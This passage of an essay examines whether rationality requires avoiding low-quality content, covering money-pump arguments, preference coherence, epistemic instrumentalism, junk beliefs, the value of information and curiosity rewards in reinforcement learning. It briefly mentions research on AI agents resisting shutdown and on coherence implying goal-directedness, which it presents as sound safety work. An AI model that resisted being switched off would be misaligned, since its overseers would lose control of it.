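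Suppose Ada holds a ticket for the soap. A dealer offers to swap it for the film for a payment of 1, and she accepts because she prefers the film by more than that. He then offers the news in place of the film for another 1, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers the soap in place of the news for 1, and she accepts. She now holds the ticket she started with and is 3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Each trade followed her preferences, yet she would agree that the result is worse than refusing to deal. This criticism relies only on her own ranking, not on the idea that soaps are bad.

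But the story assumes that Ada considers each trade as if it were the last. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the most thorough recent defence of this kind of reasoning, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that foresight defeats the simple pump. If Ada knows the whole series in advance, she can work backwards. Once she held the news, she would pay to return to the soap, so accepting the second trade would leave her with the soap and 3 less. She would rather keep the film, so she pays 1 for it and stops. Since she prefers the film at that price to the soap, she has lost nothing by her own standards.

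A cleverer dealer can still exploit her. Suppose he announces three offers, any of which ends the dealing if she takes it:

1. She may pay 1 and keep her soap ticket.
2. If she declines that, she may swap the soap for the news at no charge.
3. If she declines that too, she may swap the soap for the film at no charge.

Ada reasons backward from the last offer. At the third offer she would take the film, because she prefers it to the soap. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to the film, and since she prefers the news to the film, she would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would therefore lead to the news. She prefers the soap to the news even at a cost of 1, so she pays. If she had declined every offer, she would have kept the soap for free.

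This design also avoids a difficulty with earlier pumps that worked against agents with foresight. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, those pumps relied on the agent continuing to trust her own rationality even after she had acted irrationally. This pump doesn't need that assumption, because the rational choice at each stage ends the series. Gustafsson accepts that Ada's payment is perfectly sensible, given what she knows she would do later. He criticizes her cyclic preferences, because they keep her from getting the free soap.

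Several premises are open to dispute. One is that only the options still ahead of Ada bear on what it is rational for her to do. Someone who rejects this could say that she should resolve at the outset to refuse every offer and keep to that, though Gustafsson argues that resoluteness does not rescue cyclic preferences. He also assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. Without this premise, an Ada who never meets such a dealer could reject the argument, and it isn't obvious that she would be wrong. A simpler objection to cyclic preferences needs no dealer. If Ada is offered all three programmes at once, she will prefer another to whichever she picks, so her ranking can't guide her choice, which is what preferences are for.

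Even if the money pump argument fully succeeds, it doesn't show that anything is wrong with Ada's taste. She can break the cycle, and so escape the pump, by reversing any one of the three preferences. If she comes to prefer the soap to the film, she will rank the soap first, the news second and the film last. If she reverses a different preference, the news or the film will come first. Coherence doesn't determine which preference she should reverse. It also doesn't give her a reason to watch the soap, just as the intention to pass a class did not make it true that Way's student ought to cheat.

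### Broome's argument that coherence alone constrains nothing

The coherence view is meant to be a middle position. Its defenders accept any single preference and criticise only combinations of preferences. John Broome calls them moderate Humeans, and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) he argues that their position is untenable. His argument starts from a harmless practice common among decision theorists.

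*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) introduces reindividuation with an example of Amartya Sen's. A guest may choose one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. Offered a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. Offered both apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices look cyclic, but nobody would call him irrational. Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host the small one, but not if it leaves the host an orange, so these are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes properly, his choices are no longer cyclic.

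Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering to do it, but not if he has turned down Rome. So there are two ways of staying at home, and his ranking is transitive: home (having refused Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (having refused mountaineering).

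But anyone can do the same with any cycle. Ada can say that watching the soap instead of the news is one outcome and watching it instead of the film is another. She can then rank the first above the news, the news above the film, and the film above the second. If every difference between outcomes counts, no choices between pairs of programmes can violate transitivity, because an option never has to appear in two comparisons under the same description. Transitivity was supposed to separate the moderate Humean from someone who permits everything, but it no longer does, since it rules out nothing Ada might choose.

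Broome thinks transitivity can constrain preferences only if we say that some differences between outcomes don't matter. We might count outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we might distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but hold that rationality requires indifference between those that differ only trivially. Both approaches imply that certain preferences are irrational whatever else the agent prefers, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

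James Dreier defends the moderate Humean in *Rational preference* (1996). According to Mamou, Dreier thinks that Broome's remedy is more drastic than the problem requires. We can ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turned down. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care how the options were paired, the finer description is a pretence and his preferences are irrational. If he does care, we should be able to find a further preference that shows it. For instance, he should prefer staying at home having refused Rome to going mountaineering. Nobody could ever face that choice, because Rome and mountaineering would each have to be the only alternative to staying at home. But Maurice can think about it, and his answer has to fit with his other preferences.

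Mamou objects that this test rules out people whose preferences seem just as reasonable. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and prefers home to Rome only because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to rank home above mountaineering under any description, so she fails Dreier's test. The counterexample shows that Dreier's question was too narrow, but it doesn't undermine his idea. For Mauricette, Rome is the outcome that changes with the alternative, and if we ask her to compare Rome with and without the option of home, she will prefer Rome without it, as we would expect. Mamou anticipates this repair and objects that agents would then have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could claim to be rational. That seems a fair complaint about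 a procedure for testing coherence, but it has less force against Dreier's account of what coherence consists in, since people can have consistent attitudes without having checked them all.

Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory applies only after someone has described the problem, and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Whether it does is a separate question that neither decision theory nor the moderate Humean has to answer. Mamou admits that an opponent of Hume might still win the argument over how to describe the problem. But a Humean has a natural answer there too, which is that the right description of Ada's options mentions what she in fact cares about, and that depends on her psychology and not on any standard of taste.

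The answer works, but it makes transitivity a condition on what goes on in Ada's mind, so her choices alone no longer show whether she meets it. This hardly matters if we can ask her and trust her reply. It matters more if she is a machine and an observer has only a record of her behaviour, because any record is coherent under some description of the outcomes. A robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. So anyone who measures the coherence of a language model's choices must first decide what counts as the same outcome. This is one reason why writers on AI disagree about how much coherence implies. In posts collected on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, Rohin Shah denies that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour, and Katja Grace argues that they imply a force towards it.

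The money pump argument also faces Broome's problem. Ada could avoid the three-offer trap by ranking "the soap at a cost of 1, when I could have kept it for nothing" below the news. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle much like Broome's, on which outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He applies it to the traveller, who may rationally care about being a coward but not about which trip was the alternative. So the fullest defence of the coherence conditions relies on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, as Broome predicted. A Humean who wants to use the money pump has to rely on Dreier's weaker test, and then she cannot use the argument against anyone who sincerely minds paying for what they could have had for free.

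Even if Broome is right and the Humeans are wrong, a critic of Ada gains very little. A rule against preferring one thing to another when they don't differ in any way worth caring about doesn't apply to the soap and the drama, which differ in plot, acting, length and familiarity. To show that Ada is irrational, the critic needs a rule that requires her to prefer the drama, and that is a far stronger demand than indifference between things with no relevant differences. Still, if Broome is right that reason can rule out some preferences by their content, Humeans can no longer object in principle that it never does.

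### Nozick's additions

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), tried to strengthen the coherence view without listing things worth wanting. He suggested several conditions, including that a rational person prefers her preferences to be coherent, other things being equal. She also prefers to have whatever she needs for this, such as staying alive and being able to think. Her desires should be in equilibrium with her beliefs about what caused them, so that learning where a desire came from would not undermine it.

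These conditions do constrain content somewhat. Swapping "being alive" and "being dead" in a rational person's ranking would usually violate them. Other things being equal, they also count against Hume's agent, who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, because that agent would lose every precondition of having preferences. But swapping "soap" and "documentary" still makes no difference. Ada would fail the conditions only if the soaps dulled her mind until she couldn't keep her preferences in order, or if she would be embarrassed to learn how she came to like them, perhaps through an advertising campaign. Even that origin might not embarrass her, since many people know they like their music because of what was on the radio when they were fifteen, and they still like it.

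### Does rationality require even these conditions?

Weakening the four conditions would not help a critic of Ada, since removing one can only permit more patterns of preference. The dispute matters because the conditions may be too strict, in which case Ada could violate them and still be rational.

Continuity is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. It implies that if Ada prefers gaining $10 to her present position, and her present position to death, then some small enough risk of death is worth running for the $10. Many people say they would never accept such a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Gustafsson tries to find money pumps for all four conditions but admits that he has only something close to one for continuity.

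The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, because they may end up with nothing in either case. No utility function allows both preferences. If we subtract the last column's contribution from each side, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Either these people are making a mistake or independence is not a requirement of rationality. Buchak, in *Revisiting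 Risk and Rationality*, takes the second view. She holds that agents who maximise what she calls risk-weighted expected utility are rational even though expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs disagree.

Completeness is the most disputed condition. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and Ada may have no judgement about some pairs of options. If preferences were only dispositions to choose, hers would be complete automatically, because she always ends up doing one thing or another. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality applies only to the judgements an agent makes and does not require her to have one on every question. Most decision theorists follow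 Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that Ada could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other conditions.

A gap in an agent's preferences is different from indifference, and a small bonus shows which of the two the agent has. If Ada is indifferent between two identical soap episodes on different channels, adding a dollar to either makes her prefer it. Suppose instead that she can't choose between watching the soap and telephoning her sister. Adding a dollar to either option probably won't decide it, because she has no ranking of the two, not even as equally good.

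Gustafsson describes a possible money pump for agents with gaps. Ada holds the soap ticket. The dealer offers her the phone call in its place, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the soap. He then offers to swap the call for the soap at a cost of 1. She may accept again, because losing 1 doesn't make her prefer the call. She then has the soap ticket she started with, minus 1. But her preferences don't force her to make either trade. She could have kept the call, and the dealer would have gained nothing. To turn the example into a criticism, Gustafsson adds that if a series of choices is irrational, then either some choice in it is irrational or the agent's beliefs or preferences are already at fault. He thinks it's hard to see how a requirement could guide anyone if no single choice violates it.

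The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this way of defending completeness. He argues that, contrary to the claims of some writers on AI safety, no mathematical theorem shows that all agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four conditions to a numerical representation and is not about losses. Money pump arguments are about losses, but their premises are debatable. They assume that an agent with gaps in its preferences won't follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. Under this policy, Ada would refuse to buy back the soap after giving up the free soap for the call.

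The policy never requires Ada to act against a preference, provided that she can foresee the later offers and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it did. It would have to forbid some option B, because she had turned down a better option A, and leave her with only C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. But then Ada would have foreseen that giving up A led only to worse options, and she would have kept it.

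Some replies to Thornley say that a trader can always exploit an agent with gaps, because she has no objection to swaps in either direction. But she need not accept them, and she does object to ending up worse off. Others say that if she follows the policy for long enough, she will look just like an agent with complete preferences, since every choice she makes settles how she will act in later ones. That may well be true of her behaviour, at least towards options she has already met, but it doesn't show that she had to rank them beforehand. The most serious difficulty is that, under the policy, what Ada may do now depends on what she gave up earlier, even when her present options are exactly the same. This conflicts with Gustafsson's premise that only what lies ahead should matter. Defenders of gaps can answer that remembering what one has given up is an ordinary part of carrying out a plan,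 and that the policy uses the past only where her preferences leave the choice open.

If this answer holds, the defence of completeness is weak. Some of the other defences may be weak too, since Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, as Thornley notes. The argument against cycles of strict preference does not. Thornley's interest in the question is partly practical, because he hopes that incomplete preferences could help to make artificial agents that don't resist being switched off. He has suggested that a useful agent whose goal applies only to plans that pass some check might have such preferences. The encyclopedia entry on decision theory, revised in August 2025, describes the disputes over completeness and transitivity as unsettled.

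If Ada's preferences can have gaps, she may watch the soaps without preferring them to the drama. She has granted that the drama is better written and that the soaps are easier and more familiar. Perhaps she has never found a way to weigh the one against the other, and a small improvement to either would leave her as undecided as before. If so, she turns on the soaps only because she has to turn on something, and she has no preference for low-quality content to criticise.

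## Whether caring about truth rules out junk

People often expect an intelligent agent to care about truth as well as to have coherent preferences. Ada solves hard problems, so she must be good at finding things out, but she can learn very little from a soap opera or a gossip magazine. One might argue that her concern for truth should turn her away from them, whatever her taste. This objection applies to content that contains little information, however well made it is.

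But caring about truth can mean two different things. Ada may care that her beliefs are well supported, or she may want to have more true beliefs. Epistemic rationality, as defined earlier, requires only that she believe in proportion to her evidence. Suppose she picks up a gossip sheet and reads that two actors have secretly married. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief, gives her new one:

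P(married | report) = P(report | married) × P(married) / P(report)

If the sheet prints such stories equally often whether or not they are true, then P(report | married) equals P(report), and Ada should be exactly as confident of the marriage as before. She can read the sheet from cover to cover, believe none of it, and follow the rule perfectly. A colleague who reads only scientific journals but believes every abstract follows it less well. The rule takes the evidence as given, so it gives Ada no reason to put the sheet down.

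### Kelly on spoilers and trivial truths

To try to show that Ada should also seek evidence, a critic could ask why she should believe what her evidence supports. One answer is that doing so serves the goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Philosophers call this view epistemic instrumentalism because it treats epistemic rationality as a kind of instrumental rationality. If every rational believer has that goal, then Ada has it too, and the way she spends her evenings does little to advance it.

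Thomas Kelly attacked epistemic instrumentalism in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If instrumentalism is right, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if believing the truth about it would serve a goal of hers.
2. Nobody has such a goal for every truth. Kelly does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child.
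3. Yet if Kelly stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, just as he would if he had gone looking for that evidence.
4. So epistemic reasons do not depend on a person's goals.

Kelly also mentions films he hasn't seen, whose endings he would rather not know. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, quotes a fuller version of this case by Charles Côté-Bouchard. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat that evening. That morning a colleague who assumes he has seen it shouts that a character dies. If the colleague has always been reliable, Max can't reasonably keep an open mind about the death until the evening, even though he would like to. But if he had seen the colleague coming, it would not have been irrational to hide in the lift.

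These two points are easy to confuse. *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs*, a post on a rationality forum, cites Kelly for the claim that learning spoilers is epistemically desirable because it improves one's model of the world. Kelly's argument is about someone who has already heard the spoiler, and it works precisely because he did not want to hear it. It does not depend on the claim that learning spoilers is epistemically desirable.

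The third step rests on an intuition. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz (2025) tested whether people outside philosophy share it. In one of their stories, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official state beverage, but a friend she knows to be very reliable tells her that it is milk. In two surveys of American adults, participants tended to agree that the person in the story ought to believe what she had learned, with average ratings of about 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

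Participants were less willing to accept the way Kelly sets up his cases. In the first survey, 109 of 189 people rejected at least one of the conditions, as did 174 of 301 in the second. Of the 109, 69 thought that the character did prefer true beliefs to false ones on the subject. Among those who accepted the conditions about the character's interests, preferences and information, people who said that she ought to prefer believing in line with the information were more likely to say that she ought to believe it. So many people may think that everyone should care about truth, even about Delaware's beverage. But Müller and Díaz asked what Nancy should believe once her friend had told her, not whether she should have looked it up.

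Instrumentalists have replied to Kelly in several ways. The handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* considers the suggestion that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so that anyone who has a belief inherits the aim. Kelly answers that hearts aim at pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that people with hearts have the aim that their hearts pump blood. Mark Schroeder looks for a goal that is always at stake. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to another mistake, and so on, until someone has trouble buying the shoes she wants. Willoughby objects that if so remote a chance can create a reason, then people also have reasons to ignore their evidence, since there is always some chance that this will help them. Nobody takes those reasons seriously. Whatever explains why we take reasons to follow the evidence seriously, but not these, will answer Kelly without appealing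 to remote chances.

The most promising reply is that believing on the evidence is useful in general, even if we can't find a goal it serves in every case. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, compares it with being healthy. Even people who don't value health for its own sake need it for nearly everything else they want, such as a career or a loving relationship, so their reasons to eat vegetables stay the same while their wishes change from hour to hour. Likewise, believing on the evidence helps with almost any project, keeps us in practice for occasions when accuracy matters, and stops other people from thinking us odd. Willoughby accepts that there could be a person whom it didn't help at all. For Max to be that person, he would have to care only about getting through the day and watching his show, and a god would have to guarantee that his beliefs made no difference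 to either. Willoughby doubts that our judgements about such strange cases are reliable enough to refute a theory about the actual world.

This seems a good account of why the habit of believing on the evidence is useful. It is less clear why, on this account, the evidence about Russell's left hand gives Kelly such a strong reason. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* presses a similar point about the size of a dust bunny. A true belief about that must have very little value, if any, but a person can have very strong evidence, and so a very strong epistemic reason, for holding it. Willoughby can say that the strength belongs to the general habit, but he then has to explain why the habit should bind Kelly when nothing depends on it.

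Neither view gives Ada's critics much support. If Kelly is right, she can be a fully rational believer without having truth as a goal. If Willoughby is right, she needs only as many truths as her other projects require. Valuing accuracy as a means doesn't commit her to learning every evening, just as valuing health as a means doesn't commit a person to going to the gym every evening.

The critic might say instead that true beliefs are valuable for their own sake. The handout describes a dilemma that the philosopher Stephen Grimm raised for this view. If only true beliefs about interesting or important matters have this value, it is hard to see why we criticise careless beliefs about trivial ones. Grimm imagines someone who idly counts the motes of dust on his desk, only half paying attention, and concludes that there are eighteen. His belief is unjustified, even though the number of motes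 doesn't matter. But if all true beliefs have this value, then so does an accurate count of the motes, which Grimm finds deeply implausible.

Anyone who accepts that all true beliefs have this value also has no case against Ada's reading, because an accurate gossip magazine contains many truths. One commenter on the forum post says that a day of reading celebrity magazines would increase a reader's knowledge, but that a mathematics textbook would probably increase it more. That may be right, but only if "more" refers to something other than the number of true sentences, most naturally the depth or importance of what the reader learns. A critic who appeals to importance needs a standard for which subjects deserve Ada's attention, and the value of truth doesn't supply one.

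### Junk beliefs

Some philosophers think that rationality does govern which truths are worth having. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He was opposing the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from what they already believe. The belief that it is raining, for example, implies that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or the moon is made of chalk, and so on without end. A rational person doesn't try to believe all of these, because nobody has the time or the memory to do so.

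Jane Friedman developed the idea in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). She calls a question junk for a person at a given time if settling it would serve none of the person's interests at that time. A proposition is junk if the question of whether it is true is junk. Her principle is that nobody should believe a proposition that is junk for them. If this principle is right, evidence alone can never require or even permit a belief, because the belief must also be of some use to the person. Friedman concludes that either every genuine rule about what to believe takes our interests into account, or our interests regularly override the rules that don't.

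Friedman's principle looks like the rule of rationality against filling one's head with rubbish that the critic was hoping for. The first of its two difficulties is that there may be no such rule about belief. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) argues that there isn't. In its example, you have very good evidence that it will rain, and equally good evidence that your neighbour will bring an umbrella to work if it does. You have no interest in the neighbour's umbrella, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog, and you see at once that the neighbour will bring it. According to Friedman's principle, you must not accept this conclusion, which is very hard to believe.

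A defender could say that anyone who asks a question must have some interest in the answer. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that questions come to mind in all sorts of ways. You may overhear the neighbour's name on a bus, or another neighbour may pester you about the umbrella. If the defender insists that merely asking counts as an interest, the principle no longer rules out answering any question you have asked, however useless the answer. It would then not count against the view that evidence alone determines what to believe.

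Friedman gives a stronger example elsewhere. You are standing in Manhattan with limited time to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. You could form any number of well-supported beliefs about the people going in and out of Grand Central Station nearby, but you would probably lose count, so it seems that you ought not to form those beliefs. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that something has gone wrong if you do, but they think the mistake comes before you form the belief. By the time you conclude that more people are leaving the station than entering it, you have already asked yourself the question and looked at the doors, so drawing the conclusion takes almost no extra effort.

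They therefore propose a rule about questions instead of beliefs. If a question is junk for you, you ought not to ask or consider it, but once you have, you may answer it as the evidence suggests. They support this with the example of a reader who has to read a book of bird trivia because it contains hidden directions to a large sum of money. She does nothing wrong if she happens to remember some facts about birds, but she can be criticised if she stops to wonder which species lays more eggs. The criticism is mild because, on their view, she ought not to wonder about this but breaks no strict requirement by doing so.

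Applying the rule to questions instead of beliefs brings it much closer to what people object to in Ada. They mind her wanting to find out whether the surgeon has a secret twin, not her believing it once she has seen the episode. But the other difficulty affects both versions of the rule, because Friedman defines junk by the person's own interests. Whether the surgeon has a secret twin is junk for Ada's colleague but not for Ada, who has waited all week to learn the answer. And if she has no interest in the structure of the proton, and no project that depends on it, then that is junk for her. The rule only requires an agent to keep to what she cares about, while the critic wanted to challenge what Ada cares about.

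It does apply to someone who scrolls through celebrity news without enjoying it or caring about any of the people, much like the joyless viewer in the discussion of Quinn's radios. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues also distinguish between whether a question is worth asking and whether this is the right time to ask it. If Ada starts wondering about the twin in the middle of a proof, her question serves one of her interests, but she can reasonably be criticized for her timing. She can meet that criticism by waiting until the evening.

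### What information is worth to someone with a decision to make

A better argument for seeking evidence starts from Ada's other goals. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Suppose Ada must choose an act a, and the utility u(a, s) of the act depends on which state s the world is in. If she decides now, the best she can expect is

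V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

If she looks at some evidence first, she will find one of several results e and can then choose the best act in light of it. Before looking, she can expect

V(look) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

V(look) is never lower than V(now). Whatever she finds, she can still choose the act that seems best now, and if she always did so she would get V(now) on average. She will switch only when the evidence makes another act look better. So V(look) can be higher than V(now), and the two are equal if nothing she could find would give her a reason to change her choice.

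For example, suppose Ada has to pick one of two options that are equally likely to be right. The right one yields 10 and the other yields nothing. If she guesses, she can expect 5. If she follows the advice of a source that is right 90% of the time, she can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the source is worth 4 to her. If she follows a rumour sheet that is right half the time, she can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as guessing, so the sheet is worth nothing as information.

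The sheet's usefulness depends on how far it should move Ada's beliefs, which isn't the same as how often it is true. If she knew a sheet was right only 10% of the time, it would be as useful as the good source, because she could do the opposite of what it recommended. In general, a source that Ada knows is right with probability r is worth 10 × max(r, 1 − r) − 5, which is lowest when r is one half.

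Good's theorem gives Ada a reason to read the source rather than nothing, and to prefer it to the sheet if the two are otherwise alike. But suppose she enjoys the sheet, and the pleasure is worth 5 to her on the same scale, while the source gives her none. She has time to read only one before she must choose.

| What Ada reads | Expected payoff from her choice | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
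| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The source | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The rumour sheet | 5 | 5 | 10 |

She should read the rumour sheet. She gives up information worth 4 for pleasure worth 5, and she makes no mistake about either. She doesn't have to fool herself into thinking the sheet is reliable. She will choose between the options by guessing, and she knows this.

The result depends on the stakes. If the right option were worth 20, Ada could expect 18 from reading the source and only 15 from reading the sheet. With a prize of S, the source is the better choice when 0.9S > 0.5S + 5, or S > 12.5. So someone facing an important decision usually has a strong instrumental reason to skip the gossip, as most of us do when we read about a disease a doctor has just diagnosed. On an evening when Ada has nothing to decide, even a perfect source may be worth nothing to her as information. And if she reads fast enough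 to finish both before choosing, there is no conflict, and with the original prize of 10 she can expect 9 + 5 = 14.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because the source isn't free if Ada has to give up an evening with the sheet to read it. Commenters on the forum post similarly say that a calculation of the value of information should include the time and attention needed to collect it. The theorem also assumes that the agent will revise her beliefs correctly, and that learning something affects her utility only through her choices. Max's spoiler breaks that last condition. Learning the ending will ruin his evening without improving any of his decisions, so he is right to avoid it. Buchak has also shown that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes, in the way she thinks rationality allows, may reasonably turn down some evidence even when it is free.

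### Agents that want information for its own sake

In these examples, Ada wants information as a means. Perhaps an agent that wanted it for its own sake would avoid junk. Researchers have built such agents, but doing so was harder than one might expect.

They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. In many games the program would have to do a long series of things right before it scored its first point, so it has nothing to learn from at the start. Designers therefore add a reward for curiosity, to make the program explore. A simple version rewards it for failing to predict what it observes next. If h is everything the program has observed so far and x is the new observation, the reward can be the surprise that x causes, measured in bits:

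reward for prediction error = −log₂ P(x | h)

The program then seeks out whatever it cannot predict, even when there is nothing to learn from it. Suppose the program flips a coin that it already knows to be fair. Each result has probability one half, so each flip gives −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of surprise. The millionth flip is as rewarding as the first, though the program learns nothing about the coin from any of them.

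An alternative is to reward the program for how much its beliefs change. Let θ stand for whatever it is uncertain about, and p(θ | h) for its beliefs about θ before the observation. The reward is the distance between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before, again in bits:

reward for information gain = ∫ p(θ | h, x) log₂ [p(θ | h, x) / p(θ | h)] dθ

Flipping the fair coin now earns nothing, because no result changes what the program believes about the coin. Suppose instead that the coin may be biased, that θ is its chance of landing heads, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The first flip still causes 1 bit of surprise. If it lands heads, high values of θ become more likely and low values less so, and the new density is 2θ. The information gain is

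∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits,

and by symmetry tails gives the same. The second flip brings about 0.20 bits on average. After a hundred flips the program knows the bias fairly well, and another flip brings only about 0.007. So a program that wants information gradually loses interest in the coin, while one that wants surprise may go on flipping it for ever.

Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained a program to find its way through a virtual maze by rewarding it for prediction error. When they put a television in the maze and let the program change the channel to random pictures, it learned the maze much more slowly, because it could keep earning rewards by staying where it was and changing the channel. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It shows that a love of novelty can lead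 an agent to trash, in this case to random pictures that lack even the plots of Ada's soaps.

Later work has reduced the problem. In the same year, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, in which the program predicts how a fixed, randomly generated neural network will respond to each picture. Every picture has a definite right answer, so the program can in principle learn all of them, though a steady supply of new pictures may still distract it. A program trained this way beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that had been notoriously hard for such programs because its rewards are rare. Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta (2019) trained several predictors at once and rewarded the program for going where their predictions differed. With static, all the predictors eventually settle on the same average guess, and the reward disappears.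 Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) had the program estimate how much of its error was due to unpredictable noise, and subtracted that part from the reward.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had worked on the same difficulty since the early 1990s. His solution is to reward an agent for compression progress. Suppose it stores everything it has observed as briefly as it can. When it notices a new pattern, it can store the same history in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is its reward:

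reward for compression progress = L(old method, h) − L(new method, h),

where L is the length of the stored history h. Static earns nothing because it has no pattern. Something the agent already understands earns nothing because there is no further saving to make. The agent enjoys only the passage from one to the other.

Suppose, for instance, that an agent of this kind stores ten episodes of a soap separately, at 1,000 bits each, and then notices that they all follow one formula. If the formula takes 2,000 bits to write down and the details of each episode take another 300, the total falls from 10,000 bits to 5,000, and the agent earns a reward of 5,000. The eleventh episode follows the same formula, so the agent earns nothing from it unless it finds some further pattern. This agent would therefore give up formulaic serials fairly soon. Gossip could keep rewarding it for longer if the people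 involved had habits that it could learn gradually.

The most ambitious agents of this type are theoretical. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, including random ones, and then acts to maximise the information it expects to gain about which one it is in. Orseau's earlier knowledge-seeking agents preferred improbable observations, so they suited only worlds without randomness. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the newer agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. No real computer could run the full agent, but they tested simplified versions in toy environments, and these behaved as expected.

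A knowledge-seeking agent would probably get tired of Ada's soaps, but it wouldn't share her critics' taste either. If it came across a telephone directory of random seven-digit numbers and knew nothing about them in advance, each number would give it about 23 bits of information, over eighty times as much as the first flip of the unknown coin. All of that information would count, as long as the directory was part of the environment the agent wanted to know about. Almost nothing would be junk to such an agent in Friedman's sense, because nearly every truth about its surroundings would serve its only interest. Schmidhuber's agent would lose interest in the directory, since random numbers don't compress, but it would judge a philosophical work and a card game by the same measure. To make either agent prefer important subjects, a designer would have to decide which subjects are important and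 reward it for those.

The agents also differ from Ada in what they want for its own sake. They stop watching formulaic content because someone has rewarded them for learning. Ada is just as capable of learning, but she wants an entertaining evening. A critic who says she ought to want information as well is asking her to adopt a new final preference, and neither epistemic rationality nor Good's theorem gives her a reason to.

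### When junk damages the learner

A concern for truth might also count against junk because Good's theorem assumes that the agent handles whatever she reads correctly. An agent who can't do this may be worse off for having read something, even if it was free. The forum post's author, for example, became more persuasive through debating at school, where students argue for whichever side they are given, but later had to unlearn some of the habits to think clearly.

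The danger is greater for a language model, which learns by adjusting itself to predict the next word of a text. Training a model on a rumour sheet makes it better at producing similar text. The model doesn't weigh the rumours and set them aside, as Ada does. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Shuo Xing, Junyuan Hong and colleagues (2025) took four small models, the largest with about eight billion adjustable parameters, and trained them further on posts from Twitter, now called X. Some copies got junk and others got the same quantity of better material.

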